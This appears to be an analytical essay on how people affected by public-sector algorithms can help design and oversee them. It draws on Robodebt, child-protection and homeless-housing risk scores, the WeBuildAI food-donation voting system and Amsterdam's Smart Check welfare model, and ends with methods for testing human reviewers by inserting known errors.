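| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

Averaging assigns A$13,000 of income to the months when she had none. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns, the agency will demand A$500 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$6,500 in total, even though it paid her correctly.

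The annual total is right, so checking it against the tax record would not reveal the mistake. Income averaging also works for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so an official on a fixed salary could test it on their own pay and find nothing wrong. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by the writer of an expert report on the scheme, points out that many benefit recipients have unstable earnings. Students are especially likely to be affected because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student or casual worker could see the fault without statistics, because they know which months they worked.

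Recipients could also have told the designers how hard it would be to disprove a debt. The scheme covered earnings from the 2010–11 tax year onwards, so someone with several short jobs might have to find payslips from employers she had left five years earlier. ACOSS's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* (2025), a statement from Australia's main coalition of welfare organisations, reports that more than 400,000 people suffered severe distress.

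### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

People inside the government had identified the legal problem with Robodebt before it began, so ignorance does not explain why the scheme lasted until late 2019. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had legal advice that averaging might not be lawful. But the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal.

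Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that an assistant director had reservations in 2014 because nobody had tested the robodebt proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. A director agreed but felt he had too little time to hold it back.

Frontline staff saw the errors once the scheme was running. A former employee quoted by Riotact (2023) said staff at one service centre had noticed from the first day that averaging was unfair and did not record earnings accurately. In January 2017 the head of the department told staff it had not changed how it assessed income and calculated debts. The Canberra Times reports that a long-serving frontline worker wrote back to tell her she was being misled.

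Outside checks also failed to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, yet the scheme continued. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the method did not comply with the law. It later cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

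A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023. In her preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described how little officials thought about the effects on recipients, and how far they would go to please ministers who wanted savings. AAP, a news agency, reports that criticism was often seen as an attempt to delay government policy, and that staff felt unable to raise problems because their leaders were intimidating. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that 12 current and former public servants broke their code of conduct 97 times in total.

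The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting advocacy groups before changing the benefits system, and "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff when designing new programs. Consultation alone would probably not have been enough, since senior officials had already heard that averaging was wrong. But it might have helped by bringing the objection to people outside the department, who would have been harder to silence.

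### What a person's position lets them see

Several philosophers have argued that what people know depends on their place in society. Donna Haraway argued in *Situated Knowledges* (1988) that all knowledge is partial and comes from a particular position. On her account, a salaried official's idea of what income looks like is as much a product of circumstances as a casual worker's. She also warned against romanticising the views of people with little power, which she thought needed the same critical examination as any others.

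Standpoint theory makes the stronger claim that people at the bottom of an institution may understand parts of it better than those who run it, because they have to understand it to get by. A benefit claimant has to learn how the agency works, whereas a senior official can do well without knowing how claimants live. Many standpoint theorists add that people gain this advantage by comparing and analysing their experiences, not just by having them. One person with a false debt might assume that she filled in a form wrongly, but a hundred people who compare their letters could work out that the agency is averaging their income.

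Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives someone's word too little credibility because of prejudice. Robodebt is a plausible example, since recipients had already reported their fortnightly earnings and the agency trusted a calculated average over those reports. But it would fit Fricker's definition only if the distrust came from prejudice against people on benefits, and the pursuit of savings could explain much of it.

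Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make sense of an experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. Her best-known example is sexual harassment before the term existed. A Robodebt recipient who did not know about averaging would also have struggled to explain what was wrong, but she lacked information rather than a concept. The agency could have supplied that information by including the calculation in its letter.

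These arguments are all about knowledge. A separate, democratic argument is that people bound by a decision should have a say in it, whether or not they know anything the designers do not. If an agency had a perfect record of everyone's earnings and circumstances, it would learn much less from consulting claimants, but their right to a say would be just as strong. A former claimant who has moved abroad might have no right to a say in future rules but could still explain why averaging fails.

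An agency that consults affected people only for information can check what they say and discard what turns out to be wrong. But if they have a right to a say, the agency cannot ignore their objections just because it learned nothing new. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* extends the democratic argument to oversight bodies and holds that a regulator judging a system's developer should itself be accountable to the public.

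### What parents said about child-protection scores

American child-protection agencies have used risk models in some of their most intrusive decisions. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with the child-protection system, agency employees and service providers. They found that participants' discomfort with algorithms came largely from distrust of the existing system. A more accurate model would not necessarily remove that distrust.

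The workshops also showed how people react to being scored. In slides about the study, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, Chouldechova (2020) reports that participants approved of offering young mothers help such as home visits. But they took it as a threat if the person offering help told a mother that mothers like her had a one in five chance of losing their child. They did not want anyone to mention a statistical tool in that conversation. An agency could therefore identify the right mothers and still fail to help them because they refuse the visits. Testing the model on old records would not reveal this problem.

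Brown and colleagues worked with an agency that was developing a model, and they asked about particular design choices. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, worked independently and asked whether agencies should use such models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents an agency had investigated and people who worked in child protection. Some were both. After a short explanation of how the models work, participants discussed what an ideal system would look like and proposed changes.

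Of the 32 people who answered a survey question, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Many saw child protection as punishing struggling families instead of supporting them, and thought a risk score would lead to more investigations. Some said families already avoided asking for help because a request could lead to a report. If so, a model that treats contact with public services as a sign of risk could make families hide the problems the agency wants to find.

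One participant, who had worked in the system for 31 years, argued that if an agency has opened six cases on a family, it has failed to help that family six times. A model might treat the six cases as evidence about the parents, but they could also be evidence about the agency. Several participants wanted to use the same data to evaluate agencies and their staff, or to help parents challenge false claims.

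Others wanted changes that needed no model, such as smaller caseloads, better training and giving money directly to families. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that agencies should not use predictive models in child protection. Many participants in their workshops had serious objections and alternatives, but the workshops do not show that the alternatives would protect children better. In the Colorado trial, children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when workers could see a score, which is evidence that a score can sometimes help. That result does not rule out the possibility, raised as an objection, that the same money might have done more good if families had received it.

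Stapleton and colleagues describe how parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, successfully organised to block an algorithm that would have predicted which children were at risk of entering the juvenile justice system.

### What a housing algorithm could not see

Homeless people have also identified specific faults in a system already used to make decisions about them. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied an algorithm that an American county uses to decide who gets scarce housing first. It predicts whether a person who remains homeless for another year will have more than four emergency room visits, at least one publicly funded stay in a mental health hospital, or at least one jail booking. These predictions are combined into a score from 1 to 10, and people with higher scores get priority.

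The researchers interviewed 12 people who were or had been homeless, five staff of non-profit services and four county workers. They used comic strips to explain eight parts of the system, from its purpose to its training data. Each strip set up a design choice and left a panel blank for the participant's own idea. The researchers revealed what the county had chosen only after participants had given their ideas. Participants also saw anonymous comments from others, so a homeless person could disagree with a county worker without having to do so in person.

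Participants quickly questioned the choice of outcomes. A county worker commented that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need." Another comment from a county worker described people who visit the emergency room every week, then move into a tent and stop going. Their health is probably worse, but their hospital record makes them look healthier. One formerly homeless man said he had gone to hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him for the third time.

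Suppose 200 of 1,000 homeless people are in serious danger, and half of these 200 avoid hospitals. A model that predicted emergency visits perfectly would miss those 100 people. The county would find no errors when it checked the predictions against hospital records. The problem is the choice of what to predict, so more accurate predictions would not help.

Participants knew of other gaps. Free clinics may not keep records that reach the county, people who have just become homeless may have no record at all, and someone hiding from a violent partner may give false information. One woman had first needed housing as a former foster child without family support, but now needed it because she was too ill to work. She had tried to update her information but could not reach anyone.

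Some participants objected to the goal itself. They thought the three outcomes reflected costs to public institutions more than suffering, and a few rejected ranking people for housing because they believed everyone had a right to it. The county can house fewer than half of the people who need it, which is a good reason to have some method of ranking, but not necessarily this one.

Kuo and colleagues' interviews refute a view they found within the county, that people without AI training could not give useful feedback on the system. The researchers did not rebuild the algorithm or test whether participants' suggestions would improve it. The county had discussed its older questionnaire with service providers at least once a year, but participants said these discussions stopped when the county introduced the algorithm.

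### Frontline workers and the question of who is an expert

Frontline workers are easier for an agency to reach than homeless people or investigated parents, and they can see things that individual clients cannot because they can compare many cases. One worker in the housing study had a client with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses, yet the algorithm gave him a score of only three. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of caseworkers at one agency, describes the extra work they do to repair processes that algorithms disrupt.

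But clients do not tell frontline workers everything. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) found that families see caseworkers as representatives of the state and will not share information that might incriminate the family. A worker who reads that a man rarely goes to hospital may not know that he stays away because staff treated him as a drug user. Workers also have their own interests, and may object to a tool because it adds to their workload or support one because it protects them from blame.

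Developers have tended to seek expertise from people with formal qualifications. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems that referred to experts or non-experts. Of these, 51 gave no explicit criteria for either group, and 42 based expertise on education or professional standing. Experts took part in collecting data 44 times, but helped decide what a system should predict or how people should use it only four times. The sample includes only publications with terms such as "domain expert" in their titles, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

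Qualifications can be a poor guide to who will do a task well when it depends on local knowledge. Díaz and Smith describe a 2019 study by Patton and colleagues in which people labelled Twitter posts that might help predict violence offline. Community members recognised details of gang interactions that social work graduate students missed, even though community members had helped train the students. It is unclear whether the better labels would have produced a better model.

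Someone can be an expert on one part of a system and not another. A casual worker knows when she earned her money, and a statistician can estimate how many people are in her position. Robodebt's designers needed both kinds of knowledge before they sent the first letter.

### Disagreement, missing voices and opposed interests

Affected people often disagree with each other. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) asked 12 parents and social workers to compare pairs of families and say whether a risk model should treat them alike. In most scenarios, the participants showed little agreement. In the housing study, some participants wanted the algorithm to consider race because discrimination makes people more vulnerable, while several homeless participants wanted it to ignore race.

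This disagreement makes it harder to choose a fair rule, but it does not cast doubt on everything participants report. Two people can disagree about race and both be right that the algorithm misses those who avoid hospitals. Participants in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops also disagreed about what to abolish. One parent wanted to reform child protection and get rid of the models, while two child-protection workers wanted to abolish the system and keep the tools. An agency that asked only one of them would get a misleading idea of what the community wants.

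Small studies may also attract unusual participants. Stapleton and colleagues recruited many of the parents through an organisation that trains parent advocates, so these parents may have been more critical than most. Kuo and colleagues reached homeless people through county workers and service providers. That was a sensible way to build trust, but it probably missed many people who avoid services, whom participants thought the algorithm also missed.

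One casual worker with a false debt is enough to prove that averaging can go wrong, but a few interviews cannot establish how many people have the same problem or what most of them would prefer. To learn either, an agency needs a representative survey or a random sample of cases.

Experience can also be a poor guide to statistical patterns. Participants in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops did not want models to use demographic information or zip codes because they thought this would justify discrimination against poor and Black families. But leaving race out may not prevent discrimination, because other data can reveal much of the same information, and some research suggests that using demographics can reduce disparities. A parent cannot tell from her own case which approach would work better.

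But the parents' objection was partly moral. One said it was unfair to judge her as a parent by how many of her neighbours had been investigated. Better statistics could show that the neighbourhood helps predict risk, but not that judging her by it is fair. Other claims from experience are easier to test. The county could use death records or reports from outreach workers to check whether homeless people who suddenly stop visiting hospitals are in more danger than those who keep visiting.

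The hardest disagreements are between groups with opposed interests. A defendant awaiting trial wants to go home, but someone he has threatened may want him to stay in jail. Similarly, a parent under investigation usually wants the agency to leave her family alone, while a child she is hurting needs it to step in. Stapleton and colleagues excluded people under 18 and had only one former foster youth and one adoptee among their participants, so their workshops are much better evidence of what parents and workers want than of what children need.

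Taxpayers are affected too, since they pay for benefits. They have a legitimate interest in recovering real overpayments, but not in collecting money that was never owed and that the government later has to repay. Political philosophers disagree about whether everyone affected by a decision has a right to a say in it, or only those who must obey it. On the broader view, taxpayers and crime victims would have that right, as would benefit recipients and defendants. But taxpayers would still not be a good source of information about irregular pay. An agency may therefore need to ask one group how a rule works in practice and a much larger group whether the rule is worth having.

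## How affected people's knowledge can enter the design

People who know what a record leaves out can improve a system only if someone asks them while the design can still change. Designers make a series of choices before a system scores anyone, and affected people could influence each one.

| Choice | What participation can change |
|---|---|
| Whether to build the system | The agency may spend the money on something else, such as the smaller caseloads that parents and child-protection workers asked for |
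| What to predict | A housing score could aim at the danger a person is in instead of hospital visits and jail bookings |
| Which data to use | Designers could drop a record that is often wrong, or ask for monthly earnings in place of an annual total |
| Which errors to prefer | The agency could raise the cut-off if claimants show that a needless investigation does more harm than officials assumed |
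| What the reviewer sees | The screen could show the claimant's own explanation next to the score |
| When to stop | The agency could agree before the launch which results would end the project |

Early design choices limit what people can change by advising on later ones. If the county with the housing algorithm had asked homeless people only where to set the cut-off, their answers could have done little to help people the algorithm overlooked because they avoid hospitals.

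Some later choices still depend heavily on what affected people know. Suppose lowering a cut-off finds 10 more overpayments and sends 100 more honest claimants to an investigator. A statistician can work out those numbers, but claimants know what an investigation is like. The agency could ask claimants and taxpayers how many needless investigations they would accept to prevent one overpayment, and use the answers to set the cut-off.

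Safeguards added later may not satisfy people who object to the whole system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change the underlying rejection of AI in these decisions.

### Informing, consulting and sharing power

An agency can involve the public at every stage without letting them change anything. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, described this problem in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks participation on eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to win people over or correct their attitudes. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because officials keep the right to decide. People hold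 real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

Suppose a city plans to use a model to select benefit claims for investigation. The city informs claimants if it publishes a description of the model, and consults them if it asks for their opinions but remains free to ignore them. It placates them if it gives a few of them seats on a committee that can only advise. It shares power if it cannot start using the model without claimants' agreement, or if claimants set the cut-off for investigation themselves.

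The ladder measures who holds power, and people with power can still make bad decisions. White tenants in control of a Boston housing project could have kept Black applicants out as effectively as the housing officials did. A design project can also be on different rungs for different decisions. For example, claimants might control a model's cut-off but have no power to reject the model.

### WeBuildAI and the food charity

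412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation. Each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations on a busy day, and they often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

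For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year building an algorithm with a charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. The main question was how much further volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need.

Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and local poverty. Suppose a volunteer prefers a pantry six miles away, where 50% of residents are poor, to a pantry two miles away, where 20% are. She accepts four extra miles for 30 percentage points more poverty, so ten points are worth at least 1.3 miles to her. If she then prefers the nearer pantry to one six miles away with 30% poverty, ten points are worth less than four miles. Further comparisons narrow the range.

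A computer fits a model to these choices. The model gives a recipient with features x the score β·x, multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The computer finds the weights β that best reproduce the participant's choices, allowing for some inconsistent answers. Participants could also write their own rule by assigning points to each feature. They then compared example decisions from both models and picked the model that represented them better.

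When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda voting rule combines the rankings. With m recipients, each ranking gives m − k points to the recipient in place k, so three recipients would get 2, 1 and 0 points.

| Model's ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B > C > A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B > A > C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
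| Total | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The algorithm would recommend B. The dispatcher sees each recommended option's score, its average ranking within each group of participants and its most notable features. The dispatcher can therefore see when volunteers ranked an option far lower than recipient organisations did, which would not be visible from a single score.

In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency, which Lee and colleagues defined by the distance the food travels. The charity also learned that its managers had been making inconsistent decisions. Participants trusted the algorithm and became more sympathetic to the charity, although people may trust a system more just because they helped to build it.

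The models sometimes mispredict people's judgments. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which describes early work on the same project, reports that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and that their models predicted choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A model could therefore vote against the wishes of the person it represents in about one comparison in ten, without that person there to object.

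### What the vote leaves fixed

The people who eat the food had no vote, so staff of recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat the food generally do not know how food rescue works, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Input from staff may be adequate for questions about delivery routes, but someone who depends on a pantry might know that it runs out of food every Thursday.

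The 23 participants included all the charity's staff who oversaw donation matching. The others volunteered after the charity emailed its contact list. All but one of the 23 were white. Of the 16 who answered questions about their background, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree, and their average household income was $65,700. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more people from minority groups next.

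The researchers also chose the features. They used those that stakeholders had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed, so a widely shared concern could be left out for lack of data.

Someone must also decide how many votes each person gets. If the first voter in the table had four votes, A would beat B by 9 points to 8. The list of options can also change the result. If three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins. But if option C is added, and the first three voters rank it last while the other two rank it between B and A, B beats A by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

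Voters also cannot choose an option that is not on the list. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which examines the algorithms that assign pupils to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences may even hold back social justice. A family can rank the schools on a form, but it cannot use that ranking to ask for a better school nearby.

A more recent project gives participants some control over the voting rule. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), citizens review 30 project proposals and decide together how an algorithm should balance individual votes against shared values. The algorithm then divides the budget, and each participant gets a receipt showing how their share was spent. This makes the rule easier to challenge, but the algorithm allocates money to projects rather than making judgments about people. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests WeBuildAI's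 voting method as one way to govern AI systems that combine many people's models, but the researchers did not try it and ran their own systems centrally.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

All the participants in Pittsburgh were willing to help build an algorithm, but the people Amsterdam consulted wanted the city to abandon one. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the Amsterdam project with the city's cooperation. The Pulitzer Center carries their joint article, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

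When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select which applications to investigate, hoping to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city mainly wanted to keep people from running up debts, because recipients have to repay anything they were not entitled to. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

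The model's designers trained it on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It used 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and excluded gender and nationality. The designers chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual characteristics.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that staff had applied the target label subjectively, so the model could learn their prejudices. The label was also overrepresented in the training data, appearing in more than half of the cases, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

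According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's official entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, another investigated it and a third decided the claim. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes six questions the first employee worked through, including whether the three most important data points behind the flag clearly suggested that the claim was unlawful. This gave the employee something specific to check, unlike the unexplained flags in the childcare benefits scandal. But Çapkurt found it unclear whether the city also told flagged applicants why they had been flagged.

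### The council that said no

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. This advisory body had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and people from organisations that represent them. City employees first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began.

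After two more meetings, the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, the council also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

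The later pilot scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. If the 3% figure held for these applications, about 47 were fraudulent, so even a model that caught them all would have flagged more than seven other applications for each fraudulent one. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the city, because Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, but it shows how many people a search for something rare can affect.

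In response to the council, the designers reduced the number of variables and dropped age, but they continued developing Smart Check. Project manager Paul de Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it, and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the childcare benefits scandal had given benefit recipients reason to be wary.

### Testing for bias

The city then tested the model on recent applications. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The table's figures for the original model come from Lighthouse Reports.

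| | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Chance of a flag if there was nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in every row except the third, where it looks biased against Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports points out that when the real rate of problems differs between groups, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another.

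Mathematics cannot determine which gap matters most, so this was a good question for people who had been through an investigation. Published accounts attribute the choice to the city and do not mention the council taking part. The council had withdrawn by then, which suggests that continuing over its objections had a practical drawback.

To correct the bias, the designers changed how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. They did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and risk. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

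### The pilot and the decision to stop

In spring 2023 the city began using Smart Check on real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. The model also led to more investigations, though it was meant to reduce them. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was probably too low, which the city could have corrected easily, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

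The sources disagree about whether the model selected applications better than caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports found hardly any improvement, while the city's evaluation found that the model performed better and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the commission that approved the project, repeats the city's finding. It is also unclear whether the pilot allowed a direct comparison. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, which would leave no human selection of the same applications for comparison, but the joint article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

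The bias result is also uncertain. The city called its own analysis inconclusive. Suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 122 women and 100 men. Even if the model treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Earlier that month Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, had also recommended ending it. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty, and says the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. The city could have answered that question before the pilot, together with the people whom errors would affect.

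### What the council changed

On its website, the city says citizen participation played a "crucial role" in developing Smart Check. The council got age and some other variables removed, but it did not change the target or prevent the pilot, which started a year after the council had asked the city to stop.

According to the website, the politicians who ended the project shared the council's concerns. They shared its worry about discrimination, but the council had also objected that scoring every applicant was disproportionate. That objection would have been just as strong if the pilot had shown no bias and better results, but the city would probably have continued. The council's prediction of discrimination proved reasonable, but its refusal had little effect.

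The city's decision to run the test had some merit. The test found that caseworkers had their own bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Few agencies check for such bias before they introduce a model. Some honest applicants might have avoided an investigation if the model had worked. But when reporters asked council member Anke van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing process, she replied that the council had always said it was there. When the city stopped Smart Check, applicants went back to that process. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by the time of the 2025 article.

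Applicants could refuse to have Smart Check process their data, and none did. This is poor evidence that they accepted the system, because people who need money for rent may not read a notice closely, or may fear that refusing will look suspicious. An individual opt-out therefore cannot replace a collective decision about whether to build the system.

In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) limits a new advisory council to 12 seats and requires clients or their organisations to fill at least six. It also excludes people whose membership of the old council has ended. This brings in new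 people but loses the members who learned most from Smart Check.

### Token participation

A project can be called participatory whether it offers people a single survey or a power of veto, so the label is little guide to what they could change. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review by Delgado and colleagues, found that such projects vary widely and lack a shared set of principles.

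Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who labels images for a company participates in building its model only as a worker. An organisation that asks people for their opinions may still pay them badly. Lee and colleagues offered $10 an hour, and only 15 participants completed all the individual sessions. Amsterdam gave its council members an allowance, so the council's main problem was that it lacked power, not that its members were unpaid.

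An organisation can also recruit people who are likely to agree with it, even without meaning to. A charity that emails its contacts will mostly hear from people who like the charity, and a city that surveys its regular panel will hear from people who like answering surveys. Amsterdam's council is evidence that an established body with its own members can resist pressure to agree, but a city that wanted a favourable answer could consult someone else next time.

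An agency that repeatedly asks affected people for input without changing anything may wear them out. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of this "participation fatigue", citing Arnstein. People with the least time are likely to drop out first, leaving the agency with a less representative group.

Affected people can help shape a system without waiting to be invited. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and colleagues mention Turkopticon, a tool with which low-paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform evaluate employers and support one another. Its purpose came from the workers' needs, whereas Amsterdam's benefit recipients could only respond to a purpose that the city had chosen. A project that began with benefit recipients might have started with De Zwart's suggestion of an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

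### Better participation and its costs

The most useful change would be to ask affected people earlier, before the agency has a target or a prototype, and to make building nothing a real option with its own budget. People can then compare building a model with hiring more staff or simplifying forms. Once an agency has spent years on a model, its employees have good reasons to want the model to succeed.

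Participants also need to know what they can decide. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* tell officials to define this from the start and to explain their choices honestly afterwards. An agency could go further by answering each objection in writing and publishing the answer. If it rejects advice to stop, it could be required to get elected politicians' approval before taking the next step. Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and had no vote on whether it should go ahead.

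Different methods reach different people. The guidelines describe a panel that works alongside engineers throughout an image recognition project, which gives members time to understand the technology. Such a panel takes a lot of time and involves only a small group. Surveys reach more people but usually give them little influence. Interviews in parks and community centres can reach people who would never volunteer for a panel, though each one takes staff time. An agency could use interviews to discover problems, a survey to find out how common they are, and a panel to work on the design.

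A right to refuse a system would give participants the most power but also carries the greatest risk. Parents under investigation in Colorado might have blocked the risk score that appears to have reduced children's injuries, and the children would have had no vote. Such a right is easier to justify when the people who hold it represent everyone who would bear the consequences, but they rarely do. When interests conflict, it may be safer to let participants delay the project and force a public decision.

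Paying affected people for their advice costs little compared with building the wrong system. A panel of 15 people, each working 40 hours at €25 an hour, would cost €15,000 in pay. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Preparing material, running meetings and waiting for answers would cost more than the panel's pay, so an agency cannot convene a panel for every minor tool. According to Data & Society (2023), the uses of AI where public participation matters most include new purposes that raise ethical challenges. A model that determines whose home an investigator may visit deserves the same priority, even if the city has been making such visits for decades.

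## Testing the reviewers and deciding who may stop the system

Before approving a system such as Smart Check, decision-makers need to know whether its reviewers would catch its mistakes. None of the policies that Green surveyed required an agency to find this out before launch. Gaube and colleagues write that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, so an agency has to test its own reviewers rather than copy a design that works elsewhere.

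### Inserting known errors

The most direct test is to mix prepared cases into the reviewers' ordinary work. Specialists write the cases, agree on the right decision for each, and then attach a wrong output to some and a right output to others. Reviewers do not know which cases are tests, and the agency removes the tests before any decision takes effect.

Suppose an agency inserts 200 wrong outputs and its reviewers correct 90 of them, a detection rate of 45%. The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n cases is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 7 percentage points here, so the true detection rate for errors of this kind is probably between 38% and 52%.

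The agency also has to insert correct outputs, because reviewers may wrongly change them. If they change 20 of 400, the false override rate is 5%, with a margin of about 2 percentage points. For a system that is wrong 5% of the time, the error formula gives an error rate of 7.5% after review. Review would add errors even if both true rates were at the favourable ends of their margins. For a system that is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewers would reduce the error rate to 15%.

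The inserted cases should not make errors much more common, because people tend to catch a larger share of errors when they are frequent. If the agency spreads its test cases among 20,000 real ones, a 5% error rate rises to just under 6%.

EDPS describes an established version of this test in X-ray screening, called Threat Image Projection. Software adds fictional threats to the images at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted or missed one, so the method also trains them. A benefits agency would find this harder because a careful caseworker may telephone the claimant, and the agency would need somebody to answer as the invented claimant. Otherwise, the test would put the most careful reviewers at a disadvantage.

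Inserted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake that the test writers recognise. If officials who believed in income averaging had written a test for Robodebt, they would have marked averaged debts as correct and reviewers who rejected them as wrong. Frontline workers and affected people should therefore help write the test cases.

If software chooses which cases get a review, as it did in Yorke's experiment using a confidence score, the agency should insert the errors before that step. If only 80 of the 200 errors reach a reviewer, who corrects 45% of them, the whole process corrects 36 errors, or 18%, but a test that inserted errors only into cases already chosen for review would give a rate of 45%.

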